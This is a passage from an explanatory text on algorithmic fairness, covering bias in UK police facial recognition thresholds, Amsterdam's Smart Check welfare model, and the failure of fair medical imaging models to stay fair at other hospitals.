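A false match can harm someone in the database, who may become a suspect, but it does no direct harm to the unknown person in the picture. The wrongly matched person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the picture, so the risk to each group also depends on whom the police search for.

The National Physical Laboratory used a threshold of 0.7 to calculate who would be the top match in searches for people who were not in the set. It compared the results when searches were split equally among the six groups with the results when they followed the mix of arrests in England and Wales.

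| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false top matches, equal searches | Share of false top matches, searches that follow arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 37% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 8% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 4% | 29% |

The chance that one of these searches returned anyone also fell, from 34% with equal searches to 13% with the arrest mix. With equal searches, about 13 in every 100 therefore wrongly put a Black woman at the top of the list (0.34 × 0.37), compared with about 1 in 100 with the arrest mix (0.13 × 0.09), although the software and the threshold were the same. The National Physical Laboratory concludes that who gets searched can affect fairness more than the algorithm's own bias does.

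The algorithm can still contribute to the disparity. When searches follow the arrest mix, white men make up 69% of the people searched for but only 29% of the false top matches. Asian men make up 7% of the people searched for and 27% of the false top matches, and Black women make up 1% and 9%. An uneven search pattern and an uneven algorithm can therefore compound each other. The actual shares will differ because the police database doesn't contain equal numbers of people from each group.

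Police can check some groups at much higher rates than others. In South Wales, officers can photograph someone they have stopped and check the face on the spot. Ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people checked this way in 2025, compared with about 7% of the population, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). These checks are separate from searches of the national database, but a better algorithm wouldn't change whom officers decide to stop.

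### The month with a higher threshold

The National Physical Laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, according to a parliamentary answer by the policing minister, Jones (2026), in *Police*. Police chiefs learned of the bias that September. According to internal documents described by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed its order the next month.

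At 25,000 searches a month, that would mean 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of 14,000. According to the council's documents, the change greatly reduced the bias but also had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

The fall doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered the true positive rate only from 99% to 92%. The much larger fall in practice suggests that many of the earlier matches were wrong, that pictures from real investigations get much lower scores than the volunteers' pictures, or both. The police gave up little if most of the lost matches were wrong, but if most were right, the higher threshold made it harder to solve crimes. Checking a sample of the lost matches would have helped settle this.

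The people who chose the threshold also bore little of the harm from false matches. Investigators lose leads when the threshold is high, and a victim's case may go unsolved. A low threshold puts people in the database at risk, and they have no say in the setting and may never learn that they came up in a search. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), could not argue for them because it didn't know about the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (December 2025), a deputy commissioner complained that the office had heard of the bias only the week before.

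The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office reports that, at that threshold, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database. In the laboratory results, the rate was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85, so a rate above 99% is consistent with a threshold of 0.8 or lower. If the Home Office's figure comes from the same test, police are using a threshold at which the racial gap in false positives is large.

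### Can officers catch the false matches?

The Home Office's main defence is that the algorithm makes no decisions. A trained operator looks at every possible match, an investigating officer checks it again, and police must find other evidence before they act. The laboratory test left out these steps, so groups could differ less in who becomes a suspect than in the software's errors.

Human review may reduce the harm without reducing the inequality. Suppose officers reject 90% of false matches in every group. False positive rates of 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women would fall to 0.99% and 0.01%. Far fewer innocent people would come under suspicion, but the rate for Black women would still be 99 times the rate for white women.

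Officers' review of matches is also unreliable. In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, published the inspection the Home Office had requested. Bot Mutiny quotes its finding that some investigators didn't know that search results were "intelligence rather than evidence". Some didn't make enough further enquiries before acting on a match, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. Some users submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

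*Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, cites the inspectorate's figures that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. The share was 14% under the stricter threshold in 2024, so the higher rate is further evidence that police have not gone back to that threshold.

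Nobody seems to know how often a false match has led to an arrest. Wilding and Boffey write that, by November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. That is weak reassurance, because the inspectorate found that police don't always record their use of the system. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights to the Home Secretary, refers to allegations that police wrongly arrested men from ethnic minorities after face-recognition errors. The committee asked how the Home Office tracks such arrests and how many there have been.

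### Will a new algorithm solve the problem?

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory has tested it too. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of those tests reports that, at some settings, the algorithm is highly accurate with no significant variation between demographic groups. The *Summary* gives no error rates, so readers can't tell how large a gap the tests could have missed.

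The old algorithm could meet a similar standard at a threshold of 0.85, where differences in false positives between groups were not statistically significant, even though the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women. Both algorithms have a good setting, at least on the volunteers' pictures, but it helps only if the police use it.

The Home Office plans to recommend settings for the new service and monitor the results, but it treats later changes as operational policy for the police to decide. Police chiefs could therefore lower the threshold again if they wanted more leads. In March 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether police would have to keep to the settings that had no significant bias. It also asked whether forces outside the pilot of the new algorithm were still using the old one.

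The inspectorate was still reporting racial bias in November 2026, so the old algorithm was probably in wide use during the inspection. It is unclear whether the new one had replaced it by December.

In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published a week before the inspection, the government promises a law on police use of face recognition and an independent body with powers to enforce standards. Such a body could require police to publish their threshold and justify any change to it. So far, the government has set out only high-level proposals.

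### Amsterdam's welfare model

In Amsterdam, the gap between groups came back in the opposite direction, even though nobody had weakened the remedy. The city developed a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications that needed closer investigation for errors or possible fraud. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes the project and is part of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

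The city took more care than most. It used a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, and it left nationality, gender and age out of the inputs. It also consulted outside experts and a council representing welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project.

The first version still wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities more often than others. Proxies could explain this, as could biases in the past investigations that supplied the training data. The developers then reweighted those data, using a method related to the reweighing described earlier. Among people whose applications had contained errors, they gave less weight to those with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. In tests on past cases, the reweighted version was about equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

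In 2023, the city tried the reweighted model on live applications. This time, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. It also did not reduce the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city ended the project later that year.

The cause of the reversal isn't certain. One plausible explanation is that past investigations are a poor sample of new applications, because caseworkers chose whom to investigate. Weights that balance wrongful flags among the people investigated won't necessarily balance them among all applicants. Part of the reversal could also be chance, since the pilot was short and produced few confirmed cases.

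Amsterdam had less reason than the police to keep an unfair system, since Smart Check had no clear benefit to offset the harm. If it had found much more fraud than the caseworkers, the city would have faced the same choice as the police chiefs. The pilot was still useful because it exposed a problem that tests on old cases had missed, and did so before the city relied on the model.

### Moving a model to another hospital

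Medical imaging provides more systematic evidence that fairness can disappear when the population changes. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Nature Medicine, 2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained models to detect disease in chest X-rays, skin photographs and eye scans. Their six collections of chest X-rays came from different parts of the world, so they could correct a model with data from one place and measure the gap between groups in another.

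The models used signs of patients' race, sex and age as shortcuts. Several remedies, including adversarial training and rebalancing, largely closed the gaps between groups on new patients from the original source while keeping accuracy high, but these gains often did not carry over to other hospitals. A model's accuracy at the original source predicted its accuracy elsewhere well, but its fairness at the original source was not a good predictor of its fairness elsewhere. The models that were fairest at the original source were also the fairest elsewhere for some diseases and groups, but tended to be among the less fair for others.

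A correction made at one hospital can even create a gap at a second. Suppose a model finds 90% of advanced cases of a disease and 60% of early ones. At the first hospital, 20% of group A's cases are early, compared with 50% of group B's, so the model finds 84% of A's cases and 75% of B's. The developer then lowers the threshold for group B until the model finds 95% of B's advanced cases and 73% of B's early ones, or 84% overall.

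At the second hospital, only 20% of cases in each group are early. The uncorrected model would find 84% of cases in each group. The corrected model finds 84% of cases in group A and 91% in group B, and it probably gives more false alarms to healthy people in group B. The correction made up for a difference in when patients came for a scan, and that difference doesn't exist at the second hospital.

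Yang and colleagues found that the models whose internal features encoded the least information about patients' demographics were often the fairest at new hospitals. A developer with no data from a new hospital can therefore use this criterion to choose between models that are about equally accurate. The results of *Drop the shortcuts*, the image augmentation study mentioned earlier, are consistent with this advice. But the pattern is only a tendency, and a model that encodes little demographic information can still do badly if one group has different symptoms or worse scans.

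The hospital therefore has to measure the gap again in its own patients. In the example, it would need about 200 confirmed cases from each group before the 7-point gap was twice its standard error. A large hospital could collect that many pneumonia cases fairly quickly, but for a rare disease it might take years. Several similar hospitals could pool their cases to get an answer sooner, provided their patients come for scans at about the same stage of disease.
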